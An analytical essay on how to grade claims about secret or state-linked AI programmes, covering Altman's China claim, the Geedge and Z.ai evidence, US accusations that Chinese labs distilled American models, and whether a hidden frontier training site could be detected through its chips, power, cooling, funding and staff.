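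The first of the two assertions to grade, that Altman made the claim, is fairly well supported. The magazine's writers, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, investigated for 18 months and interviewed Altman at least a dozen times, according to StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*. Officials who met him could know what he said. This assertion earns a B2. The retellings do not improve the grade, because they all go back to the same article. They also differ on the details. Kanchwala describes a meeting in 2017, while Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* describes Altman repeating the claim to officials from that year on. Readers who need to know which is right can check the magazine article.

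OpenAI did object to the article, but over a different allegation. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that the company disputes having taken seriously an idea for playing world powers off against each other. That objection is easy to mistake for a denial of the claim examined here. The alleged plan does bear on motive, though. Futurism quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, describing it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would need to fund the company. If that is right, people at OpenAI were already thinking about how fear of a rival could bring in money.

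The claim that China had such a project is much weaker. Altman helped to lead a young American laboratory and had no obvious way to learn about a classified Chinese one. He also stood to gain a great deal if officials believed him. A fair grade is F4. The F reflects his lack of a record as a source on Chinese secrets, and the 4 reflects that officials, who had better access than he did, could not confirm the story. A 5 would require positive evidence that there was no project. Altman may have made an innocent mistake, since China published its national AI plan in July 2017 and he may have heard that ambition described as an existing programme.

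### The Geedge documents

Geedge Networks sells a commercial version of China's Great Firewall, the system that filters the country's internet. In September 2025 somebody posted 572 GiB of internal documents, source code and software from Geedge and a related laboratory. The leaker has no record to judge and so gets an F, but that grade doesn't apply to the contents, which outsiders can test.

Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6,915,266 internet domains from the files and compared them with the two lists that censorship researchers use most. Forging this leak would have been much harder than forging a two-page memo, because it would have required working software and millions of entries that agree with one another and with what researchers can measure on the real internet. Dull details also make a leak more believable. Schneier, in *Details About Chinese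 Surveillance and Propaganda Companies*, passes on an analysis of leaked documents in which Geedge adapts its strategy to different clients and reuses equipment left behind by competitors, a detail that someone inventing a sinister programme would be unlikely to think of.

Working at Vanderbilt University, Benson and Goldstein (2026) studied the same leak in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*. They found evidence of a monitoring system that combines people's internet traffic with their location. Geedge began building behavioural profiles in 2024, according to NE Herald's *Marvel-style algorithm*, which quotes Benson telling The New York Times that the company's researchers "were trying to predict what citizens might do next and with whom".

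The word "trying" is important, and OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* reflects it by describing tools under development. NDTV's version says the company is "on the verge" of making a Marvel film plot come true. These outlets retell Barnes's New York Times report, *Chinese Company Geedge Networks Develops AI to Predict Potential Dissidents*, which is based on Vanderbilt's reading of one leak, so they count as one source. Sheffey's team is more useful as a check because it worked on the files directly, but it can only confirm what is in them, not what happened outside them.

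The claims about the monitoring system and the attempt at prediction each get an F2. The claim that the prediction works gets an F6. Raising that grade would require a record of how often the software picked out people who later did what it predicted, compared with how often a guess would have done so. Benson and Goldstein found that GoLaxy, a different Chinese company that had a leak a month earlier, profiled social media users to manipulate them with AI personas. That makes it more plausible that Geedge would want such profiles, but it is not evidence that Geedge's forecasts are accurate.

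### What the Z.ai funding records show

The suspicion about Z.ai comes from a public document. *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, describes a 78-page project report on a Chinese government website that publishes research funding records. The project ran from January 2018 to December 2021 and aimed to analyse social media posts, spot important events and map people's connections. One of its goals was a knowledge base of "China-related key persons". The National Natural Science Foundation of China and the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI) jointly funded it. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned universities and others that CGTRI has "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency.

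The founders' involvement is well documented. Li Juanzi, a Tsinghua University professor and co-founder of Z.ai, led the project with a CGTRI engineer and a professor from Southeast University. Three more founders, including the chief executive Zhang Peng, appear in a list of the project's papers, patents and software. The list's compilers stated that they could not include anyone who had not taken part. The project's leaders wrote all this for their funders, years before it could embarrass anyone. This evidence rates a B2, and looking up the listed papers and patents could raise it to a B1.

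CGTRI's link to the spy agency is less certain. MI5 is well placed to know, and its alert warned of possible criminal consequences, a serious step for a service that might have to defend it. But MI5 published its conclusion without the evidence, and the Chinese embassy in London called the allegation baseless, so a grade of B3 seems fair.

This evidence falls well short of showing that Z.ai works for Chinese intelligence. The project's partners were CGTRI and two universities, not the company, which began in 2019 when the project was already under way. The founders' names do not show what they knew about CGTRI, and MI5 issued its alert almost five years after the work ended and did not mention Z.ai. The records also do not show whether the spy agency received the software, or whether any of it went into Z.ai's models. The budget for nearly four years' work was 2.94 million yuan, roughly $440,000,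 while Z.ai is now worth about $32 billion. James Mulvenon, an American analyst who read the report for Bloomberg, thought the ministry had an obvious interest in funding such research, which is a reasonable inference about the ministry's aims. The claim about Z.ai as a company gets a 6.

The same standard applies when Chinese analysts assess American companies. In-Q-Tel, a fund the CIA set up in 1999, invests in American AI companies. If a Chinese analyst found that In-Q-Tel had invested in a start-up, that would be evidence only that American intelligence was interested in it.

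Bloomberg also reported a more recent allegation by Garnaut Global, a consulting firm run by two former national security officials. The firm found that Z.ai had posted a ledger of 2,436 flaws in Western companies' software and had told the companies about only 5% of them. Ten days later, Z.ai replaced the ledger with a notice that the Chinese government would manage such flaws through several databases, one run by the Ministry of State Security. Garnaut Global concluded that Z.ai had given the ministry access. If the firm describes the notice accurately, this is better evidence of cooperation with the spy agency than the old grant, since it concerns the company itself. But it is evidence only about what happens to the flaws Z.ai finds and doesn't show that a hidden model exists.

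### The distillation charges

The American charge that Chinese laboratories secretly train on American models has far more backers than the Z.ai story. The first sources are the American companies, which log who uses their models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions. Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini model. Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

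Those totals work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could reach in a few months, so the evidence has to come from the pattern of prompts. Anthropic explains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that a single prompt may look harmless, but that similar prompts, repeated at scale and aimed at specific abilities, reveal distillation. It also reports that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An account in such a network does not necessarily belong to a laboratory, and linking it to a named laboratory takes further evidence, most of which only Anthropic has seen.

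On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, repeated the accusation in a memo. It is best graded as a public statement by a government with an interest in the matter. Williams, in *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen*, calls it a "leaked internal memo", which suggests a secret that readers tend to trust more than a press release. But Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo sent to the heads of federal agencies on a day when the administration was making the accusation openly. A Republican committee chairman welcomed it as an "announcement". Kratsios wrote that the government "has information indicating" the campaigns, but did not say what the information was.

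#### One source, many voices

The House Select Committee on China concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation to create its R1 model. In April 2026 Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, quoted that conclusion to the committee and added that independent reporting had corroborated the claims. The institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* places press reports that OpenAI had found evidence before the committee's conclusion, so at least some of the reporting originated with OpenAI. In the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, the chairman cited another of the committee's own reports in support of the White House.

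In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their listed sources include classified briefings, talks with American AI developers, and a joint advisory that three security agencies had issued in September. In public, nearly all the first-hand evidence still comes from a few companies' logs, although a reader could easily count the White House, three agencies, two committees and a think tank as seven independent sources.

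That evidence is only partly circular. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each keep their own records, so if they separately notice the same behaviour, they confirm one another, even if all three would like protection from cheap competitors. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, the firms began sharing data on copying attempts in April, so their later reports are less independent than those of February.

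#### The September advisory

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, is more specific than Kratsios's memo. It names six Chinese companies and lists the American models that several of them copied. Outsiders can check claims this specific, and one of the lists has a problem. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. The dozen include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. DeepSeek could not have used either to train R1, which was already public in January.

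The agencies may have meant later versions of the two models, which DeepSeek went on updating, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the period they gave. The accusation could still be true, since DeepSeek could easily have used the older models on the list. But the error suggests that nobody checked the paragraph's dates, which is a reason to trust the advisory's other details a little less.

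The agencies also infer from the scale of the copying that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. They put the total at billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of that amount. This does not refute the agencies, because a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal in post-training, but the scale of the copying does not establish their conclusion either.

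Press accounts introduced errors of their own. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* called V3 "R3" and dated a July accusation to June. More seriously, the agencies' summary says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but the article makes the stronger claim that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice.

#### Kimi K3

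Kratsios made his most specific accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. He wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, using an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. According to The Insider, he also alleged that the company had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and used such chips in Thailand.

A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that his company had trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes him alongside researchers who complained that officials had offered no evidence. Xian's dates are good evidence that Fable was not the main source of K3's abilities, but they do not rule out a smaller contribution, because a laboratory can add new examples to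 an almost finished model in two weeks. The agencies' later list for Moonshot also includes several older Claude models, to which his point about timing does not apply. Some of the researchers Shen quotes argued that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output, which may matter in court but does not help establish whether Moonshot trained on that output.

Some evidence comes from K3 itself and does not depend on officials. Users reported that K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, found statistically that it did so in a significant share of answers. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that K3 does not adopt Claude's voice, and that its style does not change when it is told it is Claude. The experimenters took this to mean that any Claude material had merged into K3's ordinary character. Deliberate distillation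 would explain the mistaken identity, but so would careless collection of text from the web, which now contains many conversations with Claude. The evidence makes it more likely that K3's training data included Claude's text, but it does not show how the text got there or whether it came from Fable 5.

#### The Chinese denials

Chinese officials have denied the charges each time. In Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), the foreign ministry called the April accusation "utterly groundless". After the July charge, the Ministry of Commerce complained in *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* of sanctions on "fabricated grounds". CSET's translation of the same statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and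 argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The September reply, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), was similar. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress.

A government in Beijing's position would deny the charge whether or not it was true, so these statements hardly change the grades. They also don't address the account numbers or the traffic patterns. Xian's reply is better evidence than all of them because it contains dates that somebody can check. Moonshot could provide even better evidence by letting an outside auditor inspect K3's training data.

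| Assertion | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has copied from American models in bulk through false accounts | B2 | Several companies reported it from their own logs |
| The named Chinese laboratories were responsible | B3 | Resellers hide the final customer, and the evidence of identity is mostly private |
| Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3 | C3 | K3 sometimes calls itself Claude, but there are other explanations and the time was short |
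| Distillation is the core of Chinese AI development | C3 | The agencies infer it from a volume that is compatible with a smaller role |
| The Chinese government knew | C6 | The agencies say "likely" and give no grounds |

The agencies would ordinarily get a B on a subject so close to their work. The C reflects the impossible dates.

### Evidence that officials withhold

The November House report comes with a classified annex that might settle some of these questions. The annex is not yet evidence for public readers, who have only the word of people who say it exists. Readers should grade those people on their record, their access and their interest in being believed.

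Officials often have good reasons for secrecy. If they publish an intercept, the target learns which line to stop using, and if they publish the exact pattern that exposes a false account, the next reseller can avoid it. But an official with weak evidence or none would give the same reasons, so secrecy should not make a reader much more or less confident in the claim.

Officials' accusations are more informative when they could be proved wrong. No event could contradict Kratsios's phrase about information indicating a campaign. Journalists or Thai officials could check his charge about chips in Thailand, because data centres have addresses and owners. Prosecutors have to expose their claims to the most scrutiny, because defence lawyers can challenge their evidence. In the American chip-smuggling cases that Williams describes, that evidence included a surveillance video of a man using a hair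 dryer to move serial-number labels. An accusation that leads to an indictment therefore deserves a higher grade than one made only in a post on X.

A reader can also give more weight to a secret finding if opposition politicians, or an allied service with its own sources, have examined the file and agree. Agreement among officials of one administration is worth less, and a colleague who has read only the summary can't independently confirm the finding. American intelligence got Curveball's story from the Germans, so the two countries did not have separate sources for it.

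A government that cannot publish its evidence can usually still publish how sure it is and who disagreed. The version of the Iraq estimate released to the American public in October 2002 left out many of the doubts in the classified text, including dissents by some agencies. A reader should ask for the dissents before the intercepts, since officials can release them without exposing a source. If officials refuse to release even the dissents, the claim deserves a grade worse than 3.

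A claim graded 3 may still be true. In early 2022 American officials warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and they were right, though they kept most of their sources secret. They had also given a rough date, so the public soon found out. Claims about hidden AI programmes rarely come with a date. Evidence for Altman's claim could have emerged in the nine years before The New Yorker reported it, but the one reported attempt to check it had found nothing.

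## Checking whether the programme could be hidden

The writer of the smelter memo has no track record to judge, but a reader can still test part of his story. A site of the size he describes needs predictable quantities of chips, electricity, cooling, money and skilled people. If the company could not have obtained them, the story is false, even if the writer was honest. If it did obtain them, somebody sold, delivered or installed them and may have kept a record.

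### Power and computing capacity

An H100 draws 700 watts, and the servers, network switches and cooling around it bring the total to about 1,400 watts per chip. So 10,000 chips need about 14 megawatts, and 100,000 need about 140. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) give a similar figure of 150 megawatts for 100,000 chips in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

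At best, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so a well-run site might get 40% of that. A period of 100 days has 8.64 million seconds, so in that time 10,000 chips can perform

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The table compares this rate with the training compute of four well-known models, using figures from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The developers reported the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, and Epoch AI estimated the other two.

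| Model | Training operations | Days on 10,000 H100s | Days on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 61 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 111 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 193 | 19 |

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and the leading models of late 2026 probably took more compute to train, though their makers rarely disclose how much. If the smelter ran 100,000 chips for the four months before the memo, they could have performed about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, six times GPT-5's total. The memo's figures are therefore large enough to train a frontier model.

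The same arithmetic can discredit a claim. Suppose a defector says that a laboratory trained a model of GPT-5's size in a month on 500 H100s. Those chips could have done less than a hundredth of the work. The inputs are rough, since a less precise number format can nearly double a chip's speed and very large clusters tend to waste more time. A claim that is off by a factor of two may therefore still be true, but one that is off by a factor of a hundred needs an explanation, such as a much better training method.

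China has enough chips for such a site. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that the country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A site with 10,000 would take about 0.5% of them, and the smelter about 5%. Five percent is a large share to withhold from companies that are short of compute, and their managers might well ask where the chips had gone.

### Chips

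Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of them, three firms supply the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced printing machines. An investigator can therefore start with total production and subtract the chips with known owners.

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten did this in *How to Catch a GPU*, using Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a specific company. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the company, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could then contain at most that many chips, which would make it ten times the size of the smelter.

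Some of the missing chips went to China illegally. Epoch AI added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged by the end of 2025 and got nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Its analysts then guessed what share of smuggling is detected, with a middle guess of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each one sells. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also with a wide range.

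Customs statistics offer a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smuggling would explain the gap, although trading partners' statistics often disagree for other reasons. Individual shipments are harder to find. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched public records and identified 50 diverted shipments together worth about $13.4 million, a tiny part of a trade that others put in the billions.

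Smugglers can hide the chips behind front companies, false statements about the final customer and misleading customs descriptions. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that they can also pass an inspection by displaying replica servers that don't work. In the best-known dispute over a chip count, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

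Grunewald also uses electricity to test a claim about chips. A Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth about $2.5 billion, which would need more than 100 megawatts. Thailand's data centres have only a few hundred megawatts in total. Running all the servers there would almost certainly have made the firm one of the country's largest operators, so much of the equipment probably went elsewhere.

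Missing chips are still poor evidence of a hidden programme. One Chinese dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Most of these buyers presumably want to run a business. Somebody who needed 100,000 chips could not easily collect them in lots of 300, and would need a supply line as large as the one in the biggest case on Epoch AI's list, in which American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro.

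### Electricity

A 140-megawatt site needs a substation and high-voltage lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even public satellite pictures show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. According to the paper, it is unlikely that anyone currently supplies a large data centre through buried lines.

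This makes a disused smelter a clever choice. The power lines are already there and look exactly as they did when the plant made aluminium. But the local grid operator would see a supposedly closed factory drawing 140 megawatts day and night. A reporter would learn more from the plant's electricity bills from before and after its closure than from another anonymous official.

Outsiders seldom get such records from China, and a large, steady load does not prove that the user is training AI. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese sites. Cryptocurrency mines, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. In the United States, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Operators can also generate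 their own power, which keeps the site out of the grid's records, but they then have to bring in fuel or build a power station that others can see.

### Buildings and cooling

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. For their main result, Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment for sites of different sizes with the equipment on ordinary buildings. They checked the comparison against a test by Joshua Clymer, who had built a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that level, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts.

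Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100s, a little less than the figure above. They conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a site fits in about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a lot of cooling equipment stands out.

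Smaller sites lack this feature. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. There are also far more buildings to check. The estimate of at most 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

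Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million chips, or roughly 3 million, to particular sites. A site's absence from a public list is therefore weak evidence that the site doesn't exist. The other 85% of chips are not necessarily being hidden, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest and most visible sites, and companies such as Microsoft and Google can own chips openly without announcing which buildings they are in.

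The threshold of 10,000 is also uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis, Clymer's, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Deliberate concealment raises the threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

The clue to a site with 10,000 chips is a small building with too much cooling. A smelter is enormous, so new chillers beside its halls could pass for ordinary industrial equipment. An analyst would do better to compare pictures from before and after the supposed conversion, looking for new cooling equipment, cleared yards, and warm roofs on a factory that is meant to be shut.

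Teague and colleagues examined whether a cluster could be hidden on the seabed. One with 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 sealed pods spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Power and cooling would be manageable, and in open water with a current, the heat would probably be hard to distinguish from natural temperature variation. Maintenance is the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace parts by hand, which they can't easily do under 35 metres of water. The builders would also need one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay the necessary power cable, and satellites can track those ships.

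Teague and colleagues therefore think an operator would prefer a mine or, even more simply, an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and commuting staff attract no attention. The group reached this conclusion without considering any particular factory. It makes the method in the smelter story more plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has used it.

### Money

The servers in the Supermicro case had a list value of about $2.5 billion and were equivalent to about 141,000 H100s, or roughly $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the smelter's hardware would cost $1.8 billion. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the list price, which would raise the cost to around $3 billion. The memo does not name the company, but few private companies in China could spend that much without borrowing, and their lenders would have records of the loans.

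A Shanghai case shows how much these records can contain. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026, describes a company that pledged an Nvidia server rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The bank's filing included the rack's serial number. Reporters looked it up in a public warranty database and found that the machine was a GB300 rack, with 72 chips that American companies may not ship to China without a licence. A related customs record listed "storage chassis" at $264,108 each, which is far too much for a storage box but about right for an AI server.

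The owners were not hiding the building. Local media had described plans for as many as 800,000 servers there, and the companies involved disclosed the restricted hardware to their own lenders. The filings are good evidence of smuggling or some other breach of the export rules, but they cover only a small fraction of the planned servers and do not show what anyone was computing, so they provide very little evidence of a secret model.

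A government can avoid commercial loans by paying out of a classified budget. It can also rent computing capacity through a chain of companies with no obvious link to AI. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI rents banned servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Whoever pays, suppliers and contractors still issue invoices, and someone who installed the smelter's cooling should be able to say who paid his firm.

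### Specialists

Frontier training needs people who have done it before, or who can learn quickly from those who have. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills, though estimates run from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. If a few dozen leading researchers left their laboratories and stopped publishing at about the same time, colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American work on nuclear fission had vanished from the journals and told Stalin the Americans were probably building a bomb.

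A halt in publishing is weaker evidence of a secret programme today, because AI companies also stop publishing for commercial reasons. Job advertisements can be more useful. DeepSeek boasted in its advertisements of access to tens of thousands of chips, and one of the Shanghai companies sought engineers to work on two restricted Nvidia chip models. A careful state could hide a programme by leaving researchers with their usual employers and in their usual offices, and changing only what they work on. It may also need fewer researchers as AI systems do more of the research.

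Research itself is almost impossible to detect from outside. Scher cites a study of the technical innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Plenty of university departments have that much. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory that wants to be sure of a method must eventually test it at a larger scale, which is easier to detect.

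### Methods that need cooperation

Researchers have catalogued many more ways to check what a rival is doing, mostly for use under a future treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey, recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and several scattered sites may be able to work on one model. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and leave cameras to check that they stay there, or the chips could report their own location. Nvidia is developing a location feature for its Blackwell chips, according to a Reuters report cited by The Decoder.

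*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also from 2025, suggests checking data centres for concealed rooms. It notes that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could work even if a developer split its computing among small clusters.

Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms, eight of them aimed at covert projects, starting with whistleblowers. Scher proposes rewards modelled on those of the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Witnesses might also want asylum for their families. Another proposal borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. No state has ever used that right, which suggests that governments are reluctant to make the demand.

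Most of these methods are of little use to someone judging a claim now. China and America have not agreed to admit each other's inspectors, and many of the technical devices still need years of development.

### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

In January 2025, DeepSeek's success started an argument about whether it was hiding hardware. The company had reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which American rules barred it from buying.

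Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeek Debates*, believed instead that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. That generation includes the H100 but also weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives SemiAnalysis's breakdown as 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s, and suggests that Wang may have misunderstood the total.

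The mistake matters because an H20 performs only about 15% as many operations a second as an H100. The 50,000 Hopper chips would come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, half of what Wang's version implied. Even that figure overstates how useful the H800s are for training, because it compares only peak speed, and the H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 does.

Anyone could also test DeepSeek's account of training V3. A standard rule estimates the number of training operations as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do this in the 2.79 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported, its H800s would have had to run at about a third of their maximum speed. That rate is believable, so DeepSeek could have trained V3 with the chips it named. Anyone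 can check the parameter count in the published model, but the token count is the company's own claim.

So DeepSeek and its critics could both have been right. DeepSeek had described one training run, and the critics were describing everything the company could use. The widely reported cost of about $6 million also covered only that run. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many headlines left this out. Patel and colleagues put the total cost of the company's servers at about $1.6 billion.

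In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s bought after the export ban, while Nvidia said the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, DeepSeek published further details in *Nature*. According to a Reuters article carried by CTV News, the company put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800s, and acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this sum came on top of the $6 million for the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek's disclosures showed that it had more kinds of chip than it had first mentioned, but did not confirm that it had any H100s.

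In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned chips from the newer Blackwell generation, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, and predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the hardware from the model.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, said in November 2026 that he had found such signs anyway, in the newest models from DeepSeek and three other Chinese laboratories. In a post quoted by Blaze Media's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026), he explained that a new model starts with random weights whose pattern depends on the type of chip that generated them, and that traces of this pattern survive training. This is much better evidence than an unnamed official's word, because the models are open-weight and other researchers can repeat the test. But a developer can generate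 the starting weights on a single machine, so the traces identify a type of chip without showing how many the laboratory had or which country they were in.

The critics were right that DeepSeek had far more hardware than the 2,048 chips in the headlines. But none of this establishes how many H100s the company had in January 2025, and Wang's number still has no public support.

### What these checks cannot rule out

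A better algorithm reduces every trace at once. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a quarter each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips one year would take 2,500 the next, and the site would draw 3.5 megawatts, about the size that Clymer's program missed. But rivals benefit from most of the same progress, so it is easier to hide a model that matches last year's best than one that beats this year's. To gain a hidden lead on a small site, a developer would need a method that nobody else had found. Rahman adds that a developer could spread training over many small sites, though this would be considerably less efficient.

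Physical searches are a poor way to test whether a laboratory has stolen or distilled a rival's model. Somebody who copies the weights of a rival's best model acquires its abilities without the months of computing that satellites and electricity records might reveal. Distillation, the subject of the American accusations against Chinese laboratories, still requires training but can reduce how much a laboratory must do.

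A count of chips in China misses those that Chinese companies use abroad. American rules generally allow a Chinese company to rent restricted chips in a country such as Malaysia, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company has its headquarters in China. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba on this basis. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips. An analyst who searched all of China could therefore miss a large training run in Johor, Malaysia, although the chips' owner would know who was renting them.

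The hardest case is an ordinary commercial site used for a secret purpose. The building, chips and power lines are on public record, and nothing visible changes when the operator switches from a commercial model to a military one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Chinese analysts have the same difficulty with the United States. At the end of 2025, the American company xAI had roughly as much compute as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China. If xAI had lent 100,000 H100-equivalents to the Pentagon for a secret model, it would have used about 15% of its capacity, and satellite images would not have shown the change.

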